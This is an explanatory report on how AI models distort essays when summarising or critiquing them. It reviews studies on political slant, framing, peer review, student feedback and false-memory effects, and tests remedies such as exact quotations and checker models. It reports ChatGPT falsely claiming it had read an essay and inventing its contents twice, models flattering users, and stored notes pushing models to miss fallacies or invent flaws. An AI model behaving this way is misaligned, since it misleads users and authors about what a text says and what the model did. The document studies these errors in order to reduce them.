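Much larger tests of actual summaries have used news articles. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of 13,777 American political articles from the assistants built into the browsers Microsoft Edge, Google Chrome and Perplexity Comet. GPT-5.2 rated the political slant of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. It also labelled each text as supporting, opposing or neutral towards each of the two main parties.

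The summaries removed slant much more often than they added it. On average, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, while 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one. Summaries were neutral towards the Republican Party for 41% of the articles that favoured it but only 23% of those that criticised it. For the Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect how the articles expressed support or criticism, and not necessarily a bias in the tools.

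Errors in the ratings probably exaggerate how much slant the summaries remove. In a check on 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2's ratings of slant matched a person's 80% of the time. If it wrongly rates a neutral article as slanted and then correctly rates the summary as neutral, the summary appears to have removed slant that was never there. These errors affect the overall percentages less. GPT-5.2 rated 61% of the articles as neutral. The share was barely higher for Comet's summaries, at 63%, but rose to 68% for Chrome's and 75% for Edge's.

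The summaries were also more impersonal than the original for 73% of the articles with a personal tone, and calmer for 56% of those that expressed anger. Few of these changes would show up in a check for errors, since only 2.5% of the sentences in an average summary contradicted the article. Xia and colleagues mostly regard the calmer tone as an improvement, but acknowledge that the summaries are "less reflective of the original intent of journalists and publishers". In an opinion essay, the slant and the anger may be part of what the author wanted to convey.

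Two studies of framing, the choice of what to emphasise and in what terms, reach conclusions that seem to conflict. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models write four summaries of each of 1,000 news articles, each about 100 tokens long: faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary as left, centre or right. When a model failed to produce the slant it had been asked for, the summary was usually centrist, and the researchers conclude that models generally tend towards the centre.

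The evidence that faithful summaries drift to the centre is weaker. For five commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the judge's label for the faithful summary matched the article's published label in only 41% to 44% of cases. But on a separate set of full articles, the judge's agreement with the published labels corresponds to an accuracy of only about 47%. Most of the mismatch may therefore come from the judge or the labels, and only a few percentage points from the summaries.

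Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found instead that models gave too little space to centrist views. The 13 open models they tested had to combine several articles about one event from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. That task requires a model to choose between sources, so the result may reflect which articles it draws on more than how it treats any single one. The summaries' attitude towards the people and organisations named most often was the hardest thing to correct, and none of the prompts or selection methods the researchers tried fixed it. A summary of an essay about one politician or institution could have the same problem.

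### Measuring an essay's purpose

None of these studies measures whether a summary gives the author's actual reason for taking a position. A good reader taking the test by Liu and colleagues would assign the library essay and its faulty summary the same stance on ending late fines. The researchers suggest extending their method to framing and emphasis, but have not done so. UCLA has announced a study that will examine how summaries change the framing of news about Israel and Palestine, and will survey readers.

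Labels of political slant might reveal the change in the library summary, because concern for poorer families sounds more left-wing than concern about wasted effort. They would not reliably reveal such changes in other essays, because many essays take no political side, and two quite different reasons can belong to the same side.

Coverage scores come closer to detecting a change of purpose. ARC gave the faulty summary no credit for the passage about access, but a summary can include every claim and still change the purpose. Suppose it read: "The library should end late fines mainly because they raise only about 1% of its budget. They also keep poorer families away from a library meant for everyone, and readers should still pay for lost books." This version covers nearly all of the essay's claims, but it again makes revenue the main reason and access a minor one.

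One way to find out which reason carries the conclusion would be to ask what would defeat the argument. A person or a judge model could read either the essay or the summary, without seeing the other, and say whether the author's case would survive if certain facts were different:

| Suppose that late fines... | Library essay | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| brought in 30% of the budget | Case survives | Case fails |
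| kept nobody away | Case fails | Case survives |

If changing a fact would defeat the case in one text but not the other, the two rest on different reasons, even though they recommend the same thing. No published study appears to have tried this on summaries of essays. Choosing the right facts to vary would require understanding the essay first. The method would also suit only essays that argue for a conclusion. An essay that explores a question without settling it has no case to defeat, so a different test would be needed to catch a summary that presents it as advocacy.

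## What goes wrong when a model is asked to judge an essay?

A critic has to work out what an essay argues before deciding how good the argument is. Readers can check a summary against the essay to see whether the critic understood it. But a judgment may give only the verdict, so readers can't see whether it rests on a misreading.

Suppose a chatbot misreads the library essay as the faulty summary did and then comments, "The case is weak, because the author gives no reason for ending fines beyond the small sum they raise." This is a fair criticism of the argument in the summary but not of the essay, whose main reason is that fines keep poorer families away. A reader who asks only whether the criticism is sensible won't notice the error, and an author who trusts it may waste time adding a reason that is already there.

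A misreading is even harder to notice in a question. "Why does the author consider only revenue?" presupposes that the author considers nothing else, without saying so outright. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers before publication. One language model rewrites each comment as a list of plain statements, including those the comment only implies. A second model checks each statement against the paper, and the whole comment gets the lowest of its statements' scores. The question about revenue would become "The essay considers only revenue", which claim 2 of the essay refutes.

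Even strong models have trouble judging such comments. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a paper on language processing and one comment from a review of it. GPT-5.5 rated a random correct comment above a random factually wrong one only 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Their own system did about as well at half the cost. Some of the expert labels were doubtful, so both results probably understate how well the systems did.

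### Four kinds of error

An assessment can misreport an essay in at least four ways:

| Error | Comment on the library essay | What the essay contains |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation that is not in the text | "Calling fines 'a relic of a harsher age' is unfair." | No such phrase |
| A fault the essay does not have | "The author gives no reason beyond money." | An argument about access (claims 2 to 4) |
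| An objection it already answers | "Readers could lose books without paying." | A charge for lost books (claim 5) |
| Praise for a point it never makes | "The research on borrowing is persuasive." | No research |

In the two mistaken criticisms, the model overlooks something in the essay, whereas with invented quotations and misplaced praise it adds something. Song and colleagues found that nearly all the factual errors in reviews of language-processing papers were either misunderstandings or complaints that the paper lacked something it contained. One reviewer objected that the researchers had tested their method only on Gopher, a model outsiders can't use, but the paper also reported a test on a public model.

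Song and colleagues left out comments that only listed a paper's strengths, so false praise is harder to find in the data. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to count invented quotations in feedback separately, although they are the easiest of these errors to check.

### The essay about a dead brother

*When The Oracle Lies*, from the newsletter *Are You Experienced*, describes an assessment that ChatGPT almost entirely invented. The writer gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a link to an essay called "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" and asked for an analysis. ChatGPT replied that it had retrieved the article. It then discussed strengths and areas to develop in an essay about a 1984 television film with the same title. The real essay didn't mention the film.

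When the writer objected, ChatGPT apologised and claimed it had now read the real piece. This time it described an essay about unexpressed grief for a dead brother, but the writer has never had a brother.

As with Nilay Patel's article, ChatGPT almost certainly wrote both replies without having the text, because the link led to an intermediate page that hid it. Neither reply was therefore a misreading. After the writer pasted in the whole essay, ChatGPT described it as a reflection on how empty it can feel to create things with generative AI. The writer called that summary "fine", though flattering.

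The writer noticed the inventions at once, as most authors would. But someone asking for an opinion on another person's essay would have received a plausible list of strengths and weaknesses, with no sign that they described an essay that didn't exist.

### Comments on students' essays

When models do have the text, recent ones rarely seem to misreport student essays in their comments. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by 61 experienced American teachers with those by language models on the same 448 school essays. A comment counted as inaccurate if it misread the essay, invented or misdiagnosed a problem, or proposed a wrong correction.

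By this measure, 88.6% of the teachers' comments were accurate. The figure was 100% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 95.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and 88.3% for Qwen 3.6 27B.

The perfect scores are probably too high. Three small models judged every comment, and a larger one, Claude Sonnet 5, settled most of their disagreements. If all three small models missed an error, the comment counted as accurate. Tan and colleagues also found that the judges had accepted comments that described something as missing when it was elsewhere in the essay. The complaint that the library essay gives no reason beyond money contains the same mistake.

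The judges also wrongly rejected some teachers' comments, including terse corrections such as "comma after to" and some comments on contradictions that were visible only from the whole essay. One essay shows why those contradictions matter. The assignment asked students to choose between Policy 1, which allowed phones at lunch and in free time, and Policy 2, which banned them from school. One student endorsed Policy 2 but then argued for phones at lunch, and had apparently mixed up the numbers. A critic who relied on the opening would think the student wanted a ban.

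The models also had an easier task in one respect, because 73% of their comments were mechanical fixes, such as spelling corrections, compared with 48% of the teachers'. A model can correct spelling without understanding the argument, so its accuracy on criticisms of reasoning could be lower than its overall score.

Older models did well in a similar test. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) collected comments from human assessors and language models on 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. GPT-4 then checked the comments that proposed a specific correction. It judged that the problem was present in the text for 88% to 96% of the corrections by three human assessors, and for 95% to 100% of those by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B.

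The human figures are too low. Wang and colleagues re-examined ten problems that GPT-4 had failed to find in the students' texts, and six were there. Most of the other four seem to have come from comments filed under the wrong essay. The study also provides little evidence of how well models follow an argument, because a specific correction usually concerns a phrase or a citation.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which students rejected over 40% of comments written by AI and under 20% of those written by instructors, without knowing the source of each comment. Students can reject a comment because it is vague or unhelpful rather than wrong, so these figures are not error rates.

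Models still sometimes invent details outright. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on statistics exams. On a question about cat and dog ownership, one of the model's comments added birds and fish. The paper reports fewer than five such inventions and presents convincing but wrong explanations, which students are less likely to notice, as a greater concern.

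### Criticisms of scientific papers

Peer reviews are a harder test, because most of their comments concern evidence and reasoning. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. Some came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three models, which could also open the papers' data and code. A criticism counted as correct if the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly.

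| Reviewer | Correct criticisms |
|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% |

The scientists picked the best and worst human reviewers after rating their criticisms, which probably widens the gap between them. All three models did slightly better than the worst reviewer, but chance could explain those differences. The models' correct criticisms were more often about something significant than the best reviewer's.

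The incorrect criticisms were more often errors of judgment than misreadings. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.5 reclassify 178 criticisms, by people and models, that the scientists had rejected with an explanation. It used the explanations to sort them, and two of the researchers independently reached similar results. Of the 178, 92 were errors of judgment, such as an unreasonable demand, 65 misstated the paper, and 21 were unclear. If the same proportions applied to GPT-5.2's incorrect criticisms, about 5% of all its criticisms would misreport the paper.

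The scientists also wrote 260 comments on specific weaknesses of the AI reviews. The most common complaint, in 54 of them, was that a model had criticised something normal in the field. Another 46 were about excessive demands, and 37 were about models wrongly claiming that something was missing from the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described that correction.

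Kim and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the length of the manuscripts, which averaged 8,820 words and usually came with supplementary files. When a model had read more than it could hold at once, it replaced earlier material with a summary, which could lose details. An 800-word essay would not cause that problem, so models should raise fewer objections that the text already answers. They will still raise some if they also overlook premises for other reasons, as they do in summaries.

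Human reviewers make the same mistakes. *ReviewScore* (2025) examined reviews for AI conferences and found that 26.4% of the reviewers' questions were already answered in the paper under review, and that 15.2% of the weaknesses they listed were wrong or rested on a false premise. In the language-processing reviews that Song and colleagues used, experts found factual errors in 278 of 6,061 comments by people (4.6%) and 30 of 405 by AI (7.4%). The AI reviews date from 2024 or earlier, so this comparison is out of date. The large difference between the human rates of 15.2% and 4.6% shows how much depends on what counts as an error and which comments are included.

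### The right score for the wrong reasons

Many tests of automated graders and reviewers check only whether the model reaches the same verdict as a person. Suppose two critics each give the library essay five out of ten. One thinks the author should have explained how the town would replace the lost revenue, which the essay doesn't do. The other misreads the essay and thinks the author has no reason beyond money. Comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the misreading.

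Kim and colleagues measured how much reviewers of the same paper agreed in substance. Together, the three models commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. A test that compared verdicts could miss this difference.

Wang and colleagues had language models score literature reviews on a ten-point scale. Depending on the model, 59% to 88% of the scores were within one point of at least one human assessor's score. The researchers told the models to give a score for each criterion first and then an optional comment. Since models generate text in order, the comment could not have influenced the score it was supposed to explain. Human assessors' comments can also be loosely connected to their scores. One assessor wrote "Decent number of citations" three times and gave scores of 6, 7 and 8.

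Models can also produce reasons for a score that somebody else has chosen. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-written reviews. To do so, they had models review 800 papers and told the models which score to give each one. If human reviewers had disagreed about a paper, the models wrote a separate review for each score. Those reviews were not necessarily false, since most papers have both merits and faults, but they show that fluent reasons for a score are weak evidence that the reasons led to it.

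*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) uses cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are, to compare the explanations that models and people give for essay scores. This is more informative than comparing scores alone, but someone still has to check the explanations against the essay to know whether they are accurate. Two graders can give similar explanations because they misread the essay in the same way, or different ones because each picked a different real fault.

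### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Abdulhai and colleagues, whose experiments showed models changing the arguments of essays, also studied peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. According to an earlier analysis, AI had generated or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. Those reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research, and more on whether others could reproduce it, scale it up and apply it.

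The higher scores don't show that models are lenient judges, because reviewers chose whether to use AI. Those who did may have been more generous anyway or less willing to read closely. Some reviews may also be mislabeled.

Critics can have different priorities without misreading a text. A reviewer who cares more about reproducibility than clarity can still report a paper accurately. Similarly, a critic of the library essay who cares mainly about the budget might complain that the author doesn't explain how to replace the lost revenue. That complaint is true of the essay, even if the author thinks it unimportant, but the complaint that the author gives no reason beyond money is false whatever the critic's priorities are.

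A change in priorities can still matter, because researchers have less reason to write clearly if a fifth of reviewers stop rewarding it. But to find out whether the AI-written reviews misreported the papers, someone would have to check the reviews' statements against the papers, as Kim and colleagues did with theirs.

### Flattery

Models may praise points that an essay doesn't make because people like praise and training rewards answers that people like. A teacher who writes the newsletter Interrupted Thoughts describes the effect in *Some Basic Points About AI and Writing and Education* (2025). The teacher argued both for and against the labour theory of value, the view that a product's value comes from the work put into it, and received similar compliments for both. Such praise is not much use to an author, though this is one person's experience and both arguments may have had merit.

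Some models use stock praise much more often than others. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of ICLR papers for phrases such as "well-written" and "significant contribution". At least one appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 by people. The Llama reviews also hardly ever referred to a specific figure, table or section. A phrase like "well-written" may be true, but it doesn't depend on what the paper argues, so a model can produce it without understanding the paper.

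There is better evidence that a user's wishes can change a model's judgment. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues tested five Claude models that could save notes about a user for later conversations. Some users described a painful event and asked for kindness. In a new conversation, the researchers gave the model its own note and an argument containing a fallacy. Claude Fable 5 missed 24.2% of the fallacies with such notes and 18.7% without them. Three of the five models showed a statistically clear increase.

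### Requests for criticism

The opposite request had a much larger effect. Other users described a setback they had suffered because someone approved their work without catching its errors. The models again wrote notes, and Liang and colleagues then asked them to assess 40 sound arguments. Without notes, each model reported a flaw in at most 4% of the arguments. With notes, the rate rose to 45.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 53.9% for Fable 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7 and 64.5% for Sonnet 5.

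This is strong evidence that a wish for rigour can produce false criticism, because only the note changed. The users hadn't asked for harsh comments on these arguments. But another Claude model decided whether each response asserted a flaw, and the published rates don't distinguish a model that misread an argument from one that reported it correctly but demanded too much evidence.

Asking for a fixed number of weaknesses could have a similar effect. The library essay has only six sentences, and a model that has to list ten faults may run out of real ones. It might add criticisms that fit almost any essay, such as a lack of evidence or a failure to consider other views. These may be true, but the model can make them without checking whether they apply. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that the vast majority of GPT-4o's reviews contained very similar generic criticisms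 that human reviewers of the same papers had not made.

The evidence on quotas is mixed. In the study by Wang and colleagues, comments were optional and there was no quota, but the models always commented and always identified a problem. The students were writing in a second language, so their essays usually had real problems, and a polished essay would be a better test.

When Tan and colleagues asked models for 20 possible responses at once, the accuracy of Qwen 3.6 27B's comments fell from 88.3% to between 75.2% and 78.9%, depending on the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to about 88%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. The prompts also asked for varied responses or for an estimate of how likely each one was, so the number of responses may not be the only cause of the decline.

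An upper limit seems less risky than a quota. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with limits of five and 15 criticisms per paper. The average number of criticisms rose only from 3.6 to 7.4, so the model usually stopped well before the higher limit. A judge model rated 93.8% of the criticisms correct, significant and well supported with the lower limit, and 95.5% with the higher one.

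## Can readers catch these errors, and what reduces them?

Authors notice mistakes in summaries of their own work because they know what they wrote. Someone who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with. Someone who read the essay a day earlier is more likely to notice an error, but may still miss it.

### What a wrong summary does to memory

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested people who had seen the source themselves, though it was a video rather than a text. Each participant watched a 25-second animation of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary of the clip and answered 12 two-choice questions.

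The results cover 328 people. When the summary matched the clip, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% when the summary named the other sign. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post that describes the study in detail, reports that 96.6% of answers were right on whether the scene took place by day or at night, so people had not simply forgotten the clip.

The gap of almost 39 percentage points probably overstates the harm, because the accurate summary presumably reminded people of the right sign. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone's memory had changed, since participants who were unsure may have relied on the summary. Either way, those who answered wrongly missed an error about something they had watched.

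The researchers planted that error by editing AI-generated summaries. The models' own mistakes were mostly omissions. When ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised the clips, 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. The experiment didn't test how such an omission affects memory, but anyone who had seen the collision would probably notice that it was missing.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that participants accepted the error equally often whether they believed an AI model or a person had written the summary, and that their trust in AI or familiarity with it made no difference. Only labeling a summary as AI-written therefore seems to offer little protection. A warning about a specific kind of error might work better, but the study did not include one.

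Unlike witnesses to an accident, readers of an essay can look again. Someone who isn't sure whether the library author wanted to end all charges or only late fines can check the essay in seconds, but a fluent summary gives them no particular reason to do so.

### Changes of tone that readers cannot see

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to make buying decisions after reading either product reviews or models' summaries of them, with no way to check the summaries against the reviews. People who read the summaries chose to buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the reviews, and were willing to pay 4.5% more. The abstract gives the increase in buying as 32%, but it is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

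Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that they had deliberately used summaries that turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment shows that a large change of tone can alter a decision when the reader sees only the summary, but it doesn't measure the effect of an average summary.

Such changes may be common. When GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, the two labels differed in an average of 26% of cases across the models tested. But these labels are crude. In one review, the buyer of a Samsung tablet praised its apps, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and a summary of it negative, but ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, a news article about the study, describes the same summary as playing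 down the complaints. This disagreement suggests that a change of tone is hard to judge even with both texts side by side.

Product reviews aren't arguments, but readers of essays are also likely to respond to the version they see. Someone who cares about poorer families might support the library author's proposal after reading the essay, but be unmoved by the argument in the summary that fines are inefficient. To notice the difference, the reader would have to look for the author's main reason in the essay.

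### Instructions and length limits

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, but the effects are unpredictable. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a general request for accuracy made overgeneralised summaries more common, while in Belem and colleagues' study, instructions to preserve certainty reduced distortion.

Alessa and colleagues told models not to leave out any part of a text or change its sentiment. In an earlier version of their study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Llama 3 8B changed the sentiment of 15.2% of product reviews with this instruction and 14.5% without it. For news interviews, the figures were 21.0% with it and 21.9% without it. Each collection had 1,000 texts, so chance could explain both differences.

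The researchers tried 18 remedies. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's statement on the study, reports that none worked in every case and that some made other problems worse. One method summarised the beginning, middle and end of a review separately and then joined the parts. The joined summaries resembled the whole review more closely, but the share that favoured the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%.

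More specific requests have also had mixed results. Prompts about the key arguments helped one model with court opinions but none with scientific papers. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own work with more reasoning effort, it preserved most stances better, but not neutral ones.

A length limit looks like a simpler remedy. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* reports that limiting summaries to 50 words reduced the average rate of unfaithful verdicts from 7.2% to 5.0%. The sources were Arabic passages of very roughly 100 words, and five judge models checked every summary. The table shows how often each judge flagged summaries as unfaithful. It covers the five models that wrote summaries both with and without the limit.

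| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Jais-70B | 17.8% | 18.2% |

The whole improvement comes from one judge, Llama. The other four together gave 115 unfaithful verdicts out of 2,000 both with and without the limit. Either Llama detected errors that the others did not, or it marked long summaries as unfaithful for some other reason.

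The paper also says that Jais-70B's unfaithfulness rose from 15.7% to 18.2% under the limit. But those figures are the percentages of summaries that Jais flagged as unfaithful when it acted as a judge. The 15.7% includes summaries that Jais wrote itself, and it wrote none under the limit, so the rise does not show that shortening a summary introduces errors. The study is weak evidence that a limit removes errors.

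A word limit also does nothing to preserve the author's reasons. The faulty summary of the library essay has 27 words, so it would meet a 50-word limit.

### Retrieving supporting documents

Another common remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, which made 1,800 summaries. The models then repeated the task with ten related research abstracts in the prompt.

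An entailment model checked each sentence against the trial record. With retrieval, the share of sentences it rated as supported rose by 1.3 percentage points. A summary of 150 to 200 words has about eight sentences, so this is roughly one more supported sentence in every ten summaries. The increase is statistically significant because the sample was large, but few readers would notice it.

Even that small gain may not mean fewer unsupported claims. An annotator had scored 51 of the ordinary summaries for six kinds of problem, on a scale where 3 was fully faithful. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55. These scores had almost no correlation with the entailment model's ratings (−0.06), so retrieval could have increased or reduced unsupported claims without the change appearing in the automatic score.

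Retrieval is less useful for a short essay, because the whole text already fits in the prompt. It could even add errors. Retrieved research on library fines could lead a model to make claim (b), that studies show ending fines increases borrowing, even though the essay's author cited no such studies.

### A quotation for every claim

Requiring an exact quotation for each claim makes the model's work easier to check. Anyone can search the essay for the quoted words without relying on another model's judgment. If the words are not there, the model has invented or altered them.

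A genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with clinical claims. It discarded any quotation that wasn't word for word, then used a judge model to assess whether the rest supported their claims.

| Model | Supported, strict standard | Supported, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0% | 99.8% |
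| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.4% | 99.5% |

The difference between the columns suggests that the quotations were usually relevant but often supported only part of the claim. In the library example, a model might cite "the library should end late fines" as support for the claim that the library should stop charging for anything. The quotation is genuine and relevant, but it only supports ending late fines.

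Shorter claims may help. GPT-5.4 mini's quotations met the strict standard for 77% of claims under 25 words but 52% of those with 35 words or more. GPT-4.1 mini also did worse on the longest claims, though length made almost no difference for GPT-5 mini. A long claim has more parts, so one quotation is less likely to support all of them.

Quotations also don't prevent omissions. A model could correctly quote the sentence about the 1% and the one about ending fines and still leave out the poorer families.

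### A second model as checker

A second model can compare a summary with the essay, but its accuracy depends on what the user asks it to check. In Kaliutau's test, small judge models were much less likely to approve altered passages when given a checklist of details such as scope and frequency.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found something similar in law. Models had to decide whether the cited page of a court opinion supported a claim, and they often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. Sometimes they made up a reason why it supported the claim. A revised prompt gave them more specific instructions:

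- Check whether any quoted words appear on the page.
- Ask whether this page supports the claim, and not merely whether it covers the same topic.
- Do not write that the page "expressly states" something unless those words or a close paraphrase appear there.

The prompt also included an example of a page from the right case that did not support the claim. On hard cases, the models' recall (the share of bad citations they caught) rose by 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points in one collection and 6.5 to 35.5 in another. GPT-5's recall rose by 14.1 points when the claim contained a quotation and 10.5 points when it didn't, so searching for quoted words explains only part of the gain. Someone checking a summary could adapt the same questions by asking which sentence of the essay supports each claim, instead of whether the summary is accurate overall.

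Some systems also have a model correct the errors. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a loop in which a detector marks unsupported passages, the model rewrites them, and the detector checks the new version, until the detector finds nothing more or a fixed number of rounds is reached. *MAMM-Refine* (2025) uses several models together and separates the tasks of finding an unfaithful sentence, explaining what is wrong with it, and rewriting it.

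The accuracy of the detector limits how well automatic correction can work. Suppose that 10 out of 100 summaries contain an invented claim, and that a checker catches 70% of the faulty summaries and passes 90% of the sound ones. It will flag seven faulty summaries and nine sound ones. Of the 84 it passes, three will be faulty, which is an error rate of 3.6%, compared with 10% before checking. But more than half of its flags will be false alarms, so a model that rewrites every flagged summary may remove faithful sentences, including ones that explain the author's reasons.

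It is therefore safer to treat each flag as a reason to look at the essay. Omissions still need a separate check.

### A procedure for a short essay

These remedies catch different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. For an essay of a few hundred words, a reader and a chatbot could divide the work like this:

1. Before asking for a summary, ask the chatbot to list the conclusion, the premises and any qualifications, with one short claim per line.
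2. Require an exact quotation from the essay for each claim.
3. Search the essay for each quotation and read it beside the claim. Then look through the sentences that no quotation came from, in case the list has left something out.
4. Cross out each premise in turn and ask whether the conclusion still has support.
5. Ask for a summary based only on the corrected list, and check that it includes the premises the conclusion needs.

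Suppose that the chatbot behind the faulty library summary responds to the first two steps with three claims.

| Claim | Quotation supplied | In the essay? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines raise only about 1% of the budget | "Late fines bring in about 1% of the library's budget" | Yes | Keep it |
| Ending fines increases borrowing | "Studies show that borrowing rises" | No | Delete it |
| The library should stop charging for anything | "the library should end late fines" | Yes | Limit it to late fines |

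The search exposes the second claim immediately. The third claim passes the search, and readers can tell that it is too broad only by comparing it with its quotation.

The list has no quotation for claims 2 to 5 of the essay, which are the three premises about access and the claim about the charge for lost books. All four belong in the list.

In the fourth step, crossing out any of the three premises about access leaves a gap in the author's argument, but crossing out the revenue figure does not. The summary therefore has to explain the argument about access and can leave out the revenue. It might read: "The author argues that the library should end late fines because they keep poorer families away from a service the town pays for so that everyone can read. Readers would still pay for lost books."

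Evidence supports only part of this procedure. Searching for a quotation needs little testing, though a search can miss genuine words because of a line break or a different style of quotation mark. The clinical and legal studies support comparing each claim with the exact words cited for it, but neither used essays.

The case for making a list first is weaker. *RAGSmith* (2025), a paper on retrieval systems, describes earlier systems that select supporting passages and then write each sentence from them. That order should make a model less likely to write a claim first and look for a quotation afterwards. But prompts about key arguments have had mixed results, so the list alone may not help much.

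Crossing out premises is a reasonable idea, but no published study appears to have tested it, or the whole procedure, on short essays. Writing from the list is also untested, and the result is worth checking because, in the study by Trienes and colleagues, models' answers about what was important did not predict what they would keep in a summary.

The procedure also needs some judgment. If an author leaves a premise unstated, there is nothing to quote, and a strict reader would delete a claim that the essay implies. The list should mark such a premise as implied and quote the sentences it comes from. A genuine quotation may also express an opponent's view, so the reader has to look at the sentences around it. If the whole essay is ironic, every quotation could pass even though the list states the opposite of the author's position.

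An 800-word essay takes three or four minutes to read, and the procedure will probably take longer. It is worth the time when other people will rely on the summary, or before publishing a criticism of the essay. Someone who only wants to know what the author thinks would do better to read the essay.
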